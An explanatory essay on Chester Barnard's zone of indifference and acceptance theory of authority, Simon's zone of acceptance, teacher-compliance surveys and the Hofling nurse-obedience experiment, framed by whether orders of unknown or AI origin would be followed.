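# Barnard's Zone of Indifference and Obedience to Orders of Unknown or AI Origin

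## What is the zone of indifference?

The zone of indifference is the range of orders that a member of an organization will follow without consciously questioning their authority. Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, introduced the term in 1938 in *The Functions of the Executive*. It is part of his acceptance theory of authority, which holds that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. The zone of indifference is a large part of Barnard's explanation for why armies and telephone companies run as smoothly as they do even though every order depends on the consent of the person at the bottom.

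If people carry out most routine orders without thinking about authority, then perhaps an instruction written by an AI system could travel through a large organization without anyone noticing. Whether this follows depends on exactly what Barnard thought people leave unquestioned.

### Barnard's question

Barnard (1886–1961) joined the American Telephone and Telegraph Company as a statistical clerk in 1909 and was president of New Jersey Bell, one of its subsidiaries, from 1927 to 1948. He also directed New Jersey's relief administration during the Depression and later ran the Rockefeller Foundation.

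The book grew out of eight lectures that Barnard gave at the Lowell Institute in Boston in 1937. Roethlisberger explains in the encyclopedia article *Barnard, Chester I* that Barnard was examining his own experience as an executive, using concepts he shared with a circle of scholars at Harvard. The book was not the product of formal research, and its account of authority is based on long observation rather than measurement.

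In chapter XII, "The Theory of Authority", Barnard defined authority as a property of the communication. In the definition that Schreiber (1956) reproduces in *Management Perception*, it is the character of an order by virtue of which a member accepts it as governing what he or she contributes to the organization. An order that everybody ignores therefore has no authority, whatever the sender's title. In the more familiar "formal theory", which Newport (1967) sets out in *Authority Revisited*, authority comes from above. A manager holds it because a superior delegated it, that superior got it from someone higher, and so on up to the owners, who hold theirs from society through the institution of private property.

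Barnard borrowed an illustration from the American general James Harbord, who called the army the greatest of democracies. In Harbord's account, when the men in the ranks are ordered to advance, they take a silent, instant vote, and the army does not move until the vote passes.

Some of this is true by definition. If "authority" means the quality that gets an order accepted, no evidence about obedience could show that authority lies anywhere except with the person obeying. Barnard makes his testable claims in the rest of the chapter, where he says which orders people accept and why they rarely refuse.

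Barnard also thought that acceptance depended on more than private feeling. Isomura (2021), in *The Theory of Authority and Communication*, distinguishes a subjective and an objective aspect of authority in the chapter. The subjective aspect is the individual's decision to accept a communication. The objective aspect is the communication's official character, which ties it to the organization's common purpose. Zanda (2018), in *Barnard and the Theory of Authority*, emphasizes the objective aspect because it concerns the lines of communication that hold an organization's structure together. In Barnard's account, then, an employee deciding whether to accept an order receives it through a channel that already marks it as official.

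### Four conditions for accepting an order

Barnard held that a person can and will accept a communication as authoritative only when four conditions hold at the same time. The person must understand it and be mentally and physically able to comply with it. The person must also believe, when deciding, that it is not inconsistent with the organization's purpose and that it is compatible with his or her personal interest as a whole.

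A night clerk in a hospital supply depot might get a message from the shift manager telling them to move forty boxes of saline from bay 2 to bay 6 before morning.

Suppose the depot has renumbered its bays and the clerk cannot tell which one the manager means by "bay 6". The order fails because the clerk does not understand it. The clerk can ignore it or guess where to move the boxes, but cannot obey it. Barnard thought this was common because orders are often general, and he counted interpreting them as a considerable part of administration.

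Now suppose the clerk knows where bay 6 is but believes it holds stock awaiting destruction. Sending good saline there seems contrary to the purpose of a hospital depot, so the clerk leaves the boxes alone. If the manager explains that a crew emptied bay 6 yesterday and that it now holds outgoing stock, the conflict disappears and the clerk moves the boxes.

The condition about personal interest leaves room for some unpleasant orders, because an order only has to be compatible with the clerk's interests "as a whole". One dull or tiring night does not stop the job being worth having. But if moving the boxes means four unpaid hours after the shift, and the clerk had two nights like that last week, the clerk may decide that the job is no longer worth it. The clerk might then refuse openly, but Barnard observed that people in this position resign or, more usually, malinger and become unreliable,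 so the saline may stay in bay 2 even though nobody refused to move it.

Lastly, the clerk may understand the order, approve of it and be glad to carry it out, but the order still fails if the boxes are on a high rack and the only forklift has a dead battery. Barnard's own example was a man who cannot swim being ordered to swim a river, though he thought the usual mistake was to ask for a little more than a person can do.

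Two of the conditions depend on what the recipient believes when deciding, even if the belief is false. If the clerk wrongly thinks that bay 6 holds outgoing stock, the order meets the conditions, and good saline goes to the incinerator. None of the four conditions mentions the sender, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that sensible content does not make an order acceptable from just anyone.

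### Where the zone lies

Barnard asked his reader to imagine all the orders a person could practicably carry out, arranged by how acceptable that person finds them. Some are clearly unacceptable, and the person will certainly not obey them. Others are roughly neutral, either barely acceptable or barely unacceptable. The rest are unquestionably acceptable and make up the zone of indifference.

An order to put new expiry dates on old saline is probably clearly unacceptable to the depot clerk. An order to work on a public holiday might lie close to the neutral line, and the clerk would think about it and perhaps bargain or ask a colleague what the others are doing. An order to use bay 6 rather than bay 7 is deep inside the zone.

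Barnard wrote that orders within the zone are acceptable "without conscious questioning of their authority". His example was a soldier in an army that ordinarily moves its men within some broad region. The soldier is equally willing to go to one town or another when ordered. He may have a favourite town, and the clerk may think bay 6 a stupid choice, but both are indifferent in Barnard's sense if they don't treat the choice as a reason to ask whether the order binds them.

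Barnard explains that people do not question orders in the zone because those orders fall within the range they anticipated, in a general way, when they joined. Much of the consent in his theory is therefore given early. Donnelly (1966), in *The basic theoretical contribution of Chester I. Barnard to contemporary administrative thought*, notes that individuals in Barnard's theory first exercise their power of choice when they decide whether to join. The clerk who took the job agreed to a broad class of instructions about boxes and bays, and each new instruction relies on that agreement. Donnelly adds that Barnard thought people could become unable to choose when they face too many equal alternatives, so they may need to have their choices narrowed in order to act at all. An employee who questioned the authority behind every message would get little done.

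The four conditions are consistent with obeying an order within the zone without deliberation, because they only need to hold and nobody has to check them one by one. The clerk understands the message about bay 6, sees nothing in it that conflicts with the depot's purpose or the clerk's own interest, and can do the work, all without putting any of this into words. People start deliberating when one of the conditions visibly fails.

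Each person has their own zone of indifference, so two clerks on the same shift may have different ones. The more the inducements of membership in the organization exceed its burdens, the wider the zone. Herbert Simon adopted the idea from Barnard and renamed it the zone of acceptance.

Inside the zone of indifference, people do not question an order's authority, meaning whether it binds them. Barnard did not write that they are indifferent to where orders come from. The clerk may give no thought to the source of the bay 6 message because it came from the shift manager in the usual way, but this differs from not caring whether it came from the manager, a stranger or a machine. Barnard himself required organizations to authenticate their communications, and Donnelly lists the authentication of orders among the functions of formal relationships. The claim that an AI-originated order would pass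 unnoticed therefore needs a further premise about how people treat sources, which is not part of the definition of the zone.

### Why cooperation lasts

Donnelly quotes Barnard's remark that the acceptance theory might look like a "platform of chaos" to people who think of authority as something imposed. Barnard gave three reasons why an organization holds together even though each member can refuse any order.

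One reason is that executives in lasting organizations mostly issue orders that meet the four conditions. Competent managers do not give orders that people cannot or will not obey, and when they need something unusual, they first explain, persuade or offer something in return. They do this partly to protect themselves. Roethlisberger describes giving orders that will not be obeyed as the best way for leaders to lose the authority they supposedly have, since each open failure shows everyone that refusal is possible. Skilled executives act on this by instinct, yet Barnard found that they denied it when discussing authority in theory. They talked as though their own authority got things done, and so failed to see how many of their orders nobody carried out.

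If this is right, the smooth running of an organization is weak evidence that its members would obey any order. Managers have already held back the orders they expected to fail, so a high rate of compliance partly reflects their skill in guessing what people will accept.

The zone of indifference is another reason people seldom use their right to refuse orders. Most of the orders an organization needs to give on an ordinary day fall inside it.

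The last is pressure from the group. Someone who denies an order's authority threatens the interests of everyone who gains from the organization, unless they also find the order unacceptable. If the clerk leaves the saline in bay 2 out of spite, the drivers start late and the day shift has to fix the problem, and both will complain to the clerk. Barnard thought this pressure worked mainly through informal organization, his term for the contacts and shared habits that develop among people who work together. In his account, it keeps the zone fairly stable from day to day, when individual moods would otherwise make it vary.

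The proviso that the others find the order acceptable matters because a group has no interest in defending an order that falls outside the zone for most of its members, and may well back the person who refuses it. Roethlisberger notes that, for Barnard, informal organization also protects the integrity of the individual, which is hard to reconcile with seeing colleagues only as enforcers.

### The fiction of superior authority

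People in organizations usually talk as if authority comes from above rather than from their own consent. They say that the order came from head office, or that the manager has the authority to decide. Barnard called this the "fiction of superior authority" and thought that organizations could hardly do without it. It is a fiction because a superior has no authority until somebody accepts an order. But believing it creates a presumption in favour of orders from superiors, and lets people comply without feeling servile or losing face with their colleagues.

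Barnard saw two uses for the fiction. One is that it lets people pass responsibility upwards. A clerk who overrules the instruction about bay 6 takes on the risk of being wrong about the whole depot's stock, which the clerk is poorly placed to judge. According to Donnelly, Barnard thought the fiction was possible because most members are unwilling to accept responsibility, so they "delegate" it by following codes and procedures. Barnard considered this reluctance a far more common problem in organizations than being too eager for responsibility.

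The fiction also makes orders impersonal. People can treat an instruction as a requirement of the system rather than the will of another person, which makes it easier to accept. Someone who disobeys it for selfish or arbitrary reasons is therefore attacking the organization, not just defying a superior.

The business historian James Hoopes objected that Barnard's bottom-up picture hides the fact that corporate leaders sometimes have to use power to control and repress what their subordinates do. Barnard's theory does allow for force, however. Donnelly lists coercion among the means by which, in the theory, an organization can change its members' motives, and a threat of dismissal plainly changes which orders are compatible with a clerk's interest as a whole. But "acceptance" then covers both a person who agrees with an order and a person who is afraid of losing a job, and they may behave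 quite differently when nobody is watching.

*Incorporating the contrary*, an article on Barnard's fondness for paired opposites, makes the opposite complaint, that he defined his pairs, including those on authority, to legitimize the dominance of formal organization in society. The complaint has some merit, because Barnard lets the individual decide whether to accept each order but then describes most refusals as a harm to everyone else. But it concerns the purpose of the theory, and Barnard could still be right about how people treat orders even if the complaint is justified.

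### Authority of position and authority of leadership

The presumption in favour of superiors comes mostly from the positions they hold. Barnard observed that people treat communications from higher positions as authoritative if they are reasonably consistent with the wider view those positions are supposed to give. He called this authority of position, and it is largely independent of the ability of the person in the post. For example, a mediocre shift manager who can see stock levels for the whole depot may give better instructions about bays than a brilliant clerk who can see only one aisle.

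Some people have authority of leadership, meaning that colleagues give weight to what they say out of respect for their knowledge and understanding, whatever their position. Barnard thought that when one person has both this and authority of position, members will accept orders "far outside the zone of indifference". People may therefore still comply with orders outside the zone, but they think about them first, and their trust in the person giving the order helps them decide.

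Either kind of authority can be lost. If people in senior posts prove inept or ignorant of actual conditions, their authority disappears when someone tests it, because it always depended on subordinates choosing to accept it.

Newport thought that the acceptance theory could not explain authority by itself. He argued that subordinates obey many orders automatically out of respect for authority, even when they do not genuinely accept the manager. He also argued that a position has authority before anyone fills it and keeps it when the position falls vacant. He found it incomprehensible that lasting authority relationships could depend on subordinates' willingness to accept or reject particular managers, and he proposed combining the acceptance theory with the formal theory.

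Newport's facts are sound, but they count for less against Barnard than he supposed. The zone of indifference describes automatic obedience, and Newport's article does not mention the zone. Respect for a post regardless of its holder is what Barnard called authority of position. The remaining disagreement is over whether the authority of an empty office is real and put there by the organization, or is a settled expectation among the people below it, though on most working days nobody could tell the difference.

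How much a recipient needs to know about the source of an order depends on whether its authority comes from position or leadership. Authority of position attaches to the office, so the depot clerk can accept an instruction without knowing which of three shift managers wrote it, as long as the clerk believes it came from the shift manager's desk. Authority of leadership rests on trust in the author's good judgement, so the recipient must know, or at least think they know, who the author is.

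## What makes the zone wide or narrow?

Barnard argued that the zone of indifference widens the more the inducements of belonging to an organization exceed its burdens. Someone who barely thinks the job is worth having will therefore accept very few orders, since nearly any new demand could make them want to leave.

Barnard counted much more than pay as an inducement. His chapter on incentives includes pride in workmanship and getting on with colleagues, so the depot clerk's zone could shrink when a friend on the night shift leaves, even if the wage stays the same. This makes the claim plausible but hard to test. When people accept a wide range of orders, a defender of the theory can usually find some inducement to explain it, and Barnard offered no way to measure the balance of inducements and burdens in advance.

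### Simon's zone of acceptance

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist, built on Barnard's work in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Barnard sent him 25 pages of comments on a draft and wrote the foreword. Simon saw organizations as decision-making systems whose members supply premises for one another's decisions. In his view, an employee accepts authority by using someone else's decision as a premise for their own. Simon wrote that the subordinate "holds in abeyance his own critical faculties for choosing between alternatives" and acts because he has received a command (quoted in Danyluk, *Leadership Styles of Elementary School Principals and the Professional Zone of Acceptance*, 1984).

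Accepting authority is different from being persuaded. If the manager shows the clerk that bay 6 is nearer the loading door, the clerk uses bay 6 because it now seems better. If the clerk still thinks bay 7 is better, or has no view, but sends the boxes to bay 6 anyway, the clerk is accepting authority. Simon's account of the limits of rationality helps explain why people do this. Nobody knows all the consequences of a choice, and only a few of the possible options come to mind, so a clerk who lets the manager's decision stand often loses little and saves a good deal of thinking.

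The clerk suspends judgement only within limits, and Simon called the range of orders within those limits the zone of acceptance. It is a little wider than Barnard's zone because it also includes orders that a person notices, dislikes and follows anyway.

### Why workers sell a range of obedience

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, turned the idea into a small mathematical model that compares two contracts. In a sales contract, the buyer pays a stated price for something both sides have fully specified, such as moving forty boxes tonight. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a stated wage and lets the employer choose the task later, within an agreed range. Simon asked when both sides would prefer the employment contract, and how much authority the worker should then hand over.

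Call the set of everything the worker might do *X*, any one task in it *x*, and the wage *w*. Each side has a satisfaction function, which gives how well that side does from a particular task at a particular wage:

- Employer: *S*₁ = *F*₁(*x*) − *a*₁*w*
- Worker: *S*₂ = *F*₂(*x*) + *a*₂*w*

*F*₁(*x*) is the task's value to the employer. *F*₂(*x*) is the value to the worker of doing it, which is normally negative because most tasks are a burden. The constants *a*₁ and *a*₂ convert money into satisfaction. Zero is each side's satisfaction with no contract, so neither will sign if it expects less than zero.

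The depot clerk can serve as an example, with made-up figures and both constants set to 1. There are four possible tasks and two equally common kinds of night.

| Task | Burden on the clerk | Worth to the depot on a delivery night | Worth to the depot on a quiet night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move stock between bays | £80 | £200 | £60 |
| Count stock | £90 | £100 | £180 |
| Scrub the cold store | £120 | £100 | £190 |
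| Put new expiry dates on old saline | £1,000 | £150 | £150 |

Suppose the clerk decides about each night separately and accepts any task whose burden is no greater than the wage. At £85 a night, the clerk will only move stock. At £100 the clerk will also count stock, and at £125 will also work in the cold store. The clerk will not falsify the expiry dates at any wage the depot could sensibly pay. These numbers illustrate Barnard's claim about inducements.

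The clerk could still sell one specified task, but when the two sides agree terms, neither knows whether a given night will bring a delivery. If the depot buys only stock-moving, at £95 a night, it gets work worth £130 on average and gains £35, while the clerk gains £15. If it buys only counting, at £105, each side gains the same amount as it would from stock-moving.

If the depot instead hires the clerk for £100 and waits until each night to choose between moving and counting, it will order moving on delivery nights and counting on quiet ones. The work is then worth £190 on average, so the depot keeps £90. The clerk's burden averages £85, which leaves the clerk £15, as before. The depot gains £55 a night from waiting to choose, and the clerk loses nothing. An employer that cannot predict what it will need will therefore pay for the right to choose later, and a worker will sell that right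 cheaply if the tasks in the range are about equally tiresome.

The same reasoning sets a limit on the employer's authority. Suppose the contract also covers the cold store. On quiet nights, the depot will order scrubbing instead of counting, because scrubbing is worth £10 more to it, although it costs the clerk another £30. To stay £15 ahead on average, the clerk now needs £115 a night, and the depot's share falls from £90 to £80. Both sides can do better by keeping the cold store out of the contract. (Even at £115, the clerk would be £5 down on each night of scrubbing, and would put up with it only because the job as a whole still paid.)

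A manager's reputation for restraint can move this limit, widening the zone without any rise in pay. Simon observed that workers who expect the employer to take account of their satisfaction will work for less than workers who expect it to consider only profit. If the clerk trusts the manager to order scrubbing only when it is worth at least £30 more than counting, adding the cold store to the range leaves the clerk no worse off on ordinary quiet nights. The manager can then order the scrubbing if mould appears and the job becomes important.

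A weakness of the model is that every task has a price, so a high enough wage would bring even the false expiry dates into the accepted range. But under Barnard's conditions, a clerk who thinks an order contradicts the purpose of a hospital depot has a reason to refuse it that extra pay does not remove.

The model also has only one employer, and the worker gives the right to choose only to that employer. Real organizations delegate that right. Coleman (1981), in *Authority*, defined an authority relation as one in which a person has transferred control over some of his or her actions to somebody else. He pointed out that anyone who joins a company must also let it delegate that control, since a company can act only through people. Coleman thought wage-earners would agree to this fairly readily. They work for the money and have no stake in the goal, so it matters little to them whether an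 order comes from the person they first agreed to obey or from a deputy. The followers of a charismatic leader may hand over far more of their lives and yet refuse to take orders from a lieutenant.

If Coleman was right, an ordinary employee may not much mind which authorized person made a decision, which gives some support to the idea that employees could accept an order that originated with an AI. But he offered this as reasoning that needed empirical work, and he had only human deputies in mind. His argument also assumes that someone with authority really did delegate it, so it gives no reason to expect employees to obey an order of unknown origin.

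### Measuring the zone in schools

In most attempts to measure the zone, researchers have asked schoolteachers which of their principal's decisions they would follow. Teachers are good subjects because they have a boss, but their training also gives them their own views about how to do the job.

Clear and Seager (1971), whose work Danyluk describes, compared the influence that school administrators wanted with the influence that teachers thought legitimate. Administrators consistently wanted more than teachers would grant. How much teachers accepted depended on the kind of decision:

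- **Organizational maintenance**, such as completing reports, looking after equipment and attending meetings. Teachers accepted a good deal of direction here.
- **Professional judgement**, such as how to discipline pupils, handle a conference with parents or choose teaching materials. The zone was narrow, and Clear and Seager expected attempts at influence to get an inconsistent reception because the ground rules were unsettled.
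- **Personal matters** with little relevance to the school. The zone was very narrow, and administrators did not try to exert influence.

Daniel Kunz and Wayne Hoy (1976) concentrated on professional judgement, the area where principals could least assume that teachers would comply. They used Kunz's questionnaire, the Professional Zone of Acceptance Inventory. Each of its 30 items names an area in which the principal has made a decision alone, and teachers mark how often they would comply, from never (1) to always (5). A higher total means a wider zone.

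The teachers also rated their principals on two aspects of leadership, "initiating structure" (organizing the work and making clear who should do what) and "consideration" (showing warmth, trust and respect). Kunz and Hoy reasoned from Barnard that good leadership would improve the balance of inducements and burdens and so widen the zone.

Kunz and Hoy surveyed ten randomly chosen teachers in each of 50 New Jersey high schools and analysed 380 replies. As they had predicted, teachers had the widest zones under principals who were strong on both structure and consideration. They had also expected wider zones under warm, disorganized principals than under cold, organized ones, but the difference went the other way and was not significant. Structure had a correlation of 0.57 with the width of the zone, which fell to 0.43 when they held consideration constant. The correlation for consideration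 fell to 0.05 when they held structure constant. Teachers in these schools seem to have complied with principals who knew how to run things, and kindness added almost nothing beyond that.

Danyluk repeated the study in elementary schools in Prince George, British Columbia, using a 15-item version of the questionnaire, and got usable replies from 149 teachers in 25 schools. Teachers again had the widest zones under principals strong in both consideration and structure, but this time consideration correlated more strongly with the zone (0.46) than structure did (0.30). Danyluk suggested that high-school teachers deal mostly with heads of department and know the principal mainly as an organizer, while elementary teachers see the principal every day. This explanation is possible, but with only 25 principals, the gap between the correlations could easily be chance. Danyluk judged consideration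 more important because its result was more statistically significant, which does not test whether the two correlations differ.

Later studies support the shared finding better than they support either side of the disagreement. In *Leadership Behavior of Principals and the Zone of Acceptance of Elementary Teachers*, a study of 46 elementary schools, Hoy and Leverette Brown (1988) found that teachers tended to have wide zones when their principals combined structure and consideration. The teachers' personal characteristics mattered less than the researchers had predicted. Catlin (1983) found the same pattern at every level of schooling. Teachers there again had wider zones under cold but organized principals than under warm but disorganized ones, which counts against Danyluk's explanation.

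Greenwood (1990), in *An Investigation of Teachers' Sense of Efficacy, Principal Leadership Behaviors*, asked 322 public school teachers in Montana how far they believed in their ability to teach and to influence their superiors. Neither belief made a difference to the width of their zones. Mullins (1983), however, found wider zones among teachers who were more loyal to their principals. If these results are typical, the width of the zone depends more on someone's relationship with the person giving the orders than on their own character.

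The most detailed evidence on which decisions fall inside the zone comes from Turkey. Erdoğan and Tanrıöğen (2014), in *Okul Yöneticilerinin Öğretimsel Liderlik Davranışları ile Öğretmenlerin Mesleki Kabul Alanları Arasındaki İlişkiler*, gave a 26-item version of Kunz's questionnaire to 254 teachers in the town of Nazilli. The teachers were most willing to follow the principal's decisions about who should sit on school committees (an average of 4.42 out of 5), introducing changes to the curriculum (4.39) and methods of discipline (4.36). They were least willing to follow decisions about the content, method and assessment of lessons (3.90) and the techniques to use in class (3.88). Erdoğan and Tanrıöğen concluded that teachers regard the classroom as their own territory and do not want interference in the subjects they trained for.

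The ordering fits Barnard and Simon, since people care least about who runs a committee and most about the work they know best. Yet even the least acceptable decisions scored close to 4 ("usually comply"). The researchers stayed with the teachers while they filled in the forms, so some teachers may have given answers that sounded dutiful.

None of these studies comes close to proving Barnard's claim. The researchers used leadership as a stand-in for inducements and burdens. The same teachers rated both the principal and their own obedience, so those who simply liked their principal may have scored high on both. The questionnaire records whether teachers expect to comply, but not whether they would deliberate first, so it measures Simon's zone of acceptance and can't show how much of that zone is indifference in Barnard's sense. Every item also concerns a decision the teacher knows is the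 principal's, so the results don't show whether teachers would follow the same instruction from an unknown source.

### Does acceptance hide coercion?

James Hoopes's complaint that Barnard's bottom-up theory hides the power of corporate leaders is similar to an objection the sociologist Charles Perrow made in *Complex Organizations* (1972). Perrow thought that Barnard, by describing organizations as cooperative systems, neglected conflict and the unequal power of the people in them. For example, a worker who has rent due and no other job within reach follows orders, but it seems strange to call this "acceptance".

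Barnard's defenders can reply that the fear of dismissal is one of the things a subordinate weighs. Coleman made this argument and drew support from the earlier sociologists Max Weber and Georg Simmel. Simmel had stressed that people have some choice even under the most despotic authority. Coleman agreed, reasoning that subordinates always keep direct control of their own actions.

Williams (1968), in *The Concept of Authority*, tried to reconcile the subordinate's consent with the fact that superiors have the last word. He argued that Simon's zone allows coercion and consent to coexist, because people decide on different premises at the edge of the zone and inside it. A clerk ordered to scrub the cold store, a task at the edge, may think hard about the risk of losing the job, and an hour later move boxes, a task inside the zone, without considering that risk.

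I think this reply successfully defends the theory's logic, but Simon's model shows how much one concedes by making it. Suppose the clerk's wage is £85, so that moving stock is the only acceptable task. Then the other employers in town close, and losing the job becomes £50 a night worse than it was. The clerk will now accept any task with a burden of up to £135, which includes counting stock and scrubbing the cold store. The zone is now as wide as a wage of £135 would have made it, although the depot has not raised the clerk's wage. Someone who saw only which orders the clerk obeyed could not tell whether the zone was wide because the employer paid well or because the clerk was desperate to keep the job.

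The school studies have the same difficulty. Hoy and Leverette Brown started from the premise that effective authority involves willing compliance, but a teacher who would "always" comply out of respect gets the same score as one who would do so out of fear. Erdoğan and Tanrıöğen suggested that the law might explain some of the high scores they found in Nazilli. Turkish civil servants can get a formal warning for carrying out orders carelessly, and may lose pay or have their advancement stopped for deliberately failing to carry them out. Kunz and Hoy, however, found no significant link between a teacher's tenure and the width of the zone. If tenure in their New Jersey study meant protection from dismissal, the teachers probably did not comply out of fear of losing their jobs.

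The criticism is still right that people can obey a wide range of orders unwillingly. Coleman expected that employers would have to police workers heavily if they obeyed only for a wage, because such workers have no interest of their own in the result. Fear is unlikely to give them that interest. A frightened clerk may scrub the cold store badly, or stop as soon as the manager goes home.

It also affects how easily an odd order could go unnoticed. A contented clerk may follow a strange instruction because nothing about it prompts a question, while a frightened one may see what is strange about it but say nothing because asking is too risky.

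## Do people obey orders from a source they cannot identify?

One depot clerk moves the saline without questioning the message, and another notices something odd in it but is too frightened to ask. Both assume the shift manager sent it. Barnard thought an organization had to work to make that assumption safe, and he explained how in the same chapter that describes the zone of indifference.

### Barnard's seven rules of communication

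Barnard gave seven rules for the system that carries an organization's orders:

1. Members should definitely know the channels of communication.
2. A formal channel should reach every member, so that everyone reports to somebody.
3. The line of communication should be as short and direct as possible.
4. Messages should normally pass through the complete line, without skipping anyone.
5. The people at the centres of communication, such as managers and supervisors, should be competent.
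6. Nothing should interrupt the line while the organization is working.
7. The organization should authenticate every communication.

The rule about the complete line guards against contradictory orders. If head office writes directly to the depot clerk about the saline, the shift manager may not know and may give the clerk a different order. A message that bypasses the manager is therefore a little suspicious even when its content is reasonable, and nearly all the frauds described below depended on an excuse for bypassing the line.

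In Barnard's account, authenticating a communication requires the recipient to know three things: that the sender occupies the position they claim, that the position covers this type of communication, and that this message is an authorized one from that office. Suppose the depot gets a new shift manager. The clerk needs to know that she has the job and that shift managers decide where stock goes. The clerk also needs to know that the message about bay 6 came from her and not from a driver who found her computer unlocked.

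Barnard expected organizations to do most of this work long before a message arrived, so that the clerk would not have to go through the whole list each time. They do it through inaugurations, swearings-in, notices of appointment and introductions, which tell everybody who fills a position and what it covers. In his theory, people consent to a broad class of orders when they join, and they also learn in advance whom to take those orders from. When the message about bay 6 arrives, the clerk has little left to check except whether it looks like the manager's usual messages.

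In discussing the rule against interruption, Barnard noted that organizations that run day and night need someone to step in automatically when an officer is ill or away. He remarked that if an office fell vacant and nobody knew, the organization might run for a considerable time without serious trouble, except in an emergency, but that it would quickly become disorganized if people did know. So an office can keep its authority with no one in it, as long as the people below believe that someone is there.

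The theory therefore expects people to be indifferent to which person sent an order, but not to which office sent it.

### Unnamed, unsourced and impersonated orders

"An order from an unknown source" can describe three quite different situations.

- An **unnamed order** comes from a known office but does not say which person issued it. The clerk gets a note signed "Shift manager's desk", and any of three managers could have written it.
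- An **unsourced order** arrives through a normal channel although the recipient does not know what office, person or system produced it. "Move 40 saline, bay 2 to bay 6" appears on the clerk's handheld scanner, and the clerk has no idea whether a manager, a planner in another city or the stock software put it there.
- An **impersonated order** falsely claims to come from someone with authority. A stranger rings the depot, says he is the shift manager, and asks for the saline to go to a van outside.

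Barnard's theory plainly covers unnamed orders, which rely on authority of position.

Barnard's account also applies to impersonated orders, although he did not write it with impostors in mind. Acceptance depends on what the recipient believes when deciding, so a clerk who believes the caller is the manager should obey him as readily as the real one. This is awkward for Barnard's definition, because if authority is whatever gets an order accepted, a successful forgery has it. Barnard can avoid this by appealing to the objective side of authority, the official character that a forged order only appears to have. The recipient cannot tell the difference, which is presumably why Barnard wanted organizations to pay attention to authentication.

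Barnard's theory doesn't settle whether a clerk will obey an order from an unidentified source. On a strict reading, every scanner instruction whose author the clerk cannot name breaks the seventh rule, and the clerk ought to hesitate. But the clerk knows that the depot issued the scanner and that yesterday's instructions from it were real. Perhaps the channel then substitutes for the office, and the clerk attributes the message to "the depot" without thinking of any position inside it. Barnard's remark about the vacant office suggests this, though the people in his example believed, wrongly, that they knew which office they were obeying, while the clerk may have no belief about it at all.

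### The doctor nobody knew

The best-known experiment on obeying a stranger at work is *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, which the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966. Unlike the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's laboratory experiments on obedience, the nurses were on duty and did not know anyone was studying them.

The researchers placed a box of capsules in the medicine cabinets of 22 hospital wards. The label read "Astroten" and listed a usual dose of 5 milligrams and a maximum daily dose of 10. The researchers had invented the drug, and the capsules held only glucose. In the evening, when a nurse was likely to be alone on the ward, a man telephoned and introduced himself as a doctor whose name the nurse did not recognize. He told the nurse to give a certain patient 20 milligrams. He said he would sign the order when he reached the ward in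 about ten minutes, but he wanted the drug to have started working by then.

The nurses had several reasons to refuse. The dose was twice the maximum on the box, the drug was not on the list cleared for the ward, and the caller was a stranger. Ritchie (2013) notes in *Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships (Hofling et al., 1966)* that the hospital's rules also required doctors to give such orders in person.

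The caller followed a script, and the researchers had decided in advance when he should end the call. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* lists this as a strength of the study because other researchers could repeat the procedure exactly. An observer waited on the ward to stop each nurse before the patient got anything.

Of the 22 nurses, 21 measured out the dose and set off to give it.

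Hofling's team had also described the situation on paper to 12 graduate nurses and 21 students and asked what they would do. Ten of the graduates and all the students said they would not give the drug. Several investigators had not expected much compliance either, according to JoVE, a publisher of videos about scientific experiments.

The gap between 31 of 33 refusing on paper and 1 of 22 refusing on the ward casts doubt on questionnaire measures of obedience, such as those used with schoolteachers. But it may exaggerate how badly people predict their own behaviour. The written description presented the label, the dose and the stranger together and invited the reader to judge. A nurse on an evening shift had to notice these things while doing other work.

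When the researchers interviewed the nurses afterwards, only about half of those who had complied said they had known the dose was too high. The true share could be larger, since some may have preferred to look careless rather than servile. The nurses who missed the overdose behaved much as Barnard's zone of indifference would lead one to expect. They fetched the drug a doctor had prescribed, and the question of authority never came up. The nurses who noticed the overdose and went ahead anyway must have justified it to themselves, perhaps by assuming that a doctor would know when to exceed the dose on the box. Barnard would have called this authority of position, since they trusted the wider view that a doctor's position is supposed to give. The figure of 21 therefore includes both nurses who never had a doubt and nurses who had one and set it aside.

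The nurses could not identify the caller, but he gave a name and a department and claimed to be a doctor, and nurses took orders from doctors all day. In a large hospital, it is normal for a nurse not to have met every doctor. The call was an impersonated order in the sense used here, and it shows that a claim to hold the right office can be enough when nobody checks it. It does not show that the nurses would have acted on a typed slip saying "Astroten, 20 mg" with no doctor's name on it.

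The rule against telephone orders had probably weakened well before the experiment. *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a student guide from Get Revising, reports that 15 of the 21 nurses could recall similar incidents. If doctors on those wards often gave orders by telephone and signed for them later, the nurses who broke the written rule were following the hospital's usual practice. In Barnard's terms, the nurses had learned from experience that a doctor's position covered telephone orders, despite the written rule.

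### Nurses who knew the drug

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a second study in 1977 and subtitled it a failure to replicate. Nurses again received an order for an excessive dose, but this time the drug was Valium, a sedative they knew well, and they were free to talk to their colleagues. Rank and Jacobson thought these two changes brought the test closer to ordinary hospital life. According to Get Revising, 2 of the 18 nurses obeyed.

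Compliance therefore fell from 95 per cent to 11 per cent. Both samples were tiny, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Rank and Jacobson emphasize the nurses' knowledge of the drug. Simply Psychology reports their view that a nurse who knows what an overdose does can justify defying the doctor by pointing to the harm the patient would suffer. Knowledge probably also helps nurses notice the overdose. A nurse could discover the Astroten overdose only by comparing the label with the order, whereas a nurse familiar with Valium could recognize an overdose from the number alone. If half of Hofling's nurses really did miss the overdose, familiarity with the drug might have prevented much of the compliance before anyone needed the courage to refuse a doctor.

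The other change was that the nurses had colleagues present, and JoVE attributes the lower compliance to the chance to discuss the decision. For an unsure nurse, asking a colleague whether an order looks right is much easier than telling a doctor that he has made a mistake. The group pressure that Barnard described usually favours compliance, but here it probably favoured refusal, because the other nurses would also have found an overdose of Valium unacceptable.

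Since Rank and Jacobson changed both the drug and the nurses' company, we can't tell from these results how much each change contributed. American nurses may also have become less deferential, or more worried about being sued, in the eleven years between the two publications. JoVE mentions another study, by Krackow and Blass (1995), in which nurses who defied doctors' orders felt more personal responsibility than those who complied. That could be a lasting difference between people, but knowing the drug may also make a nurse feel more responsible for its effects.

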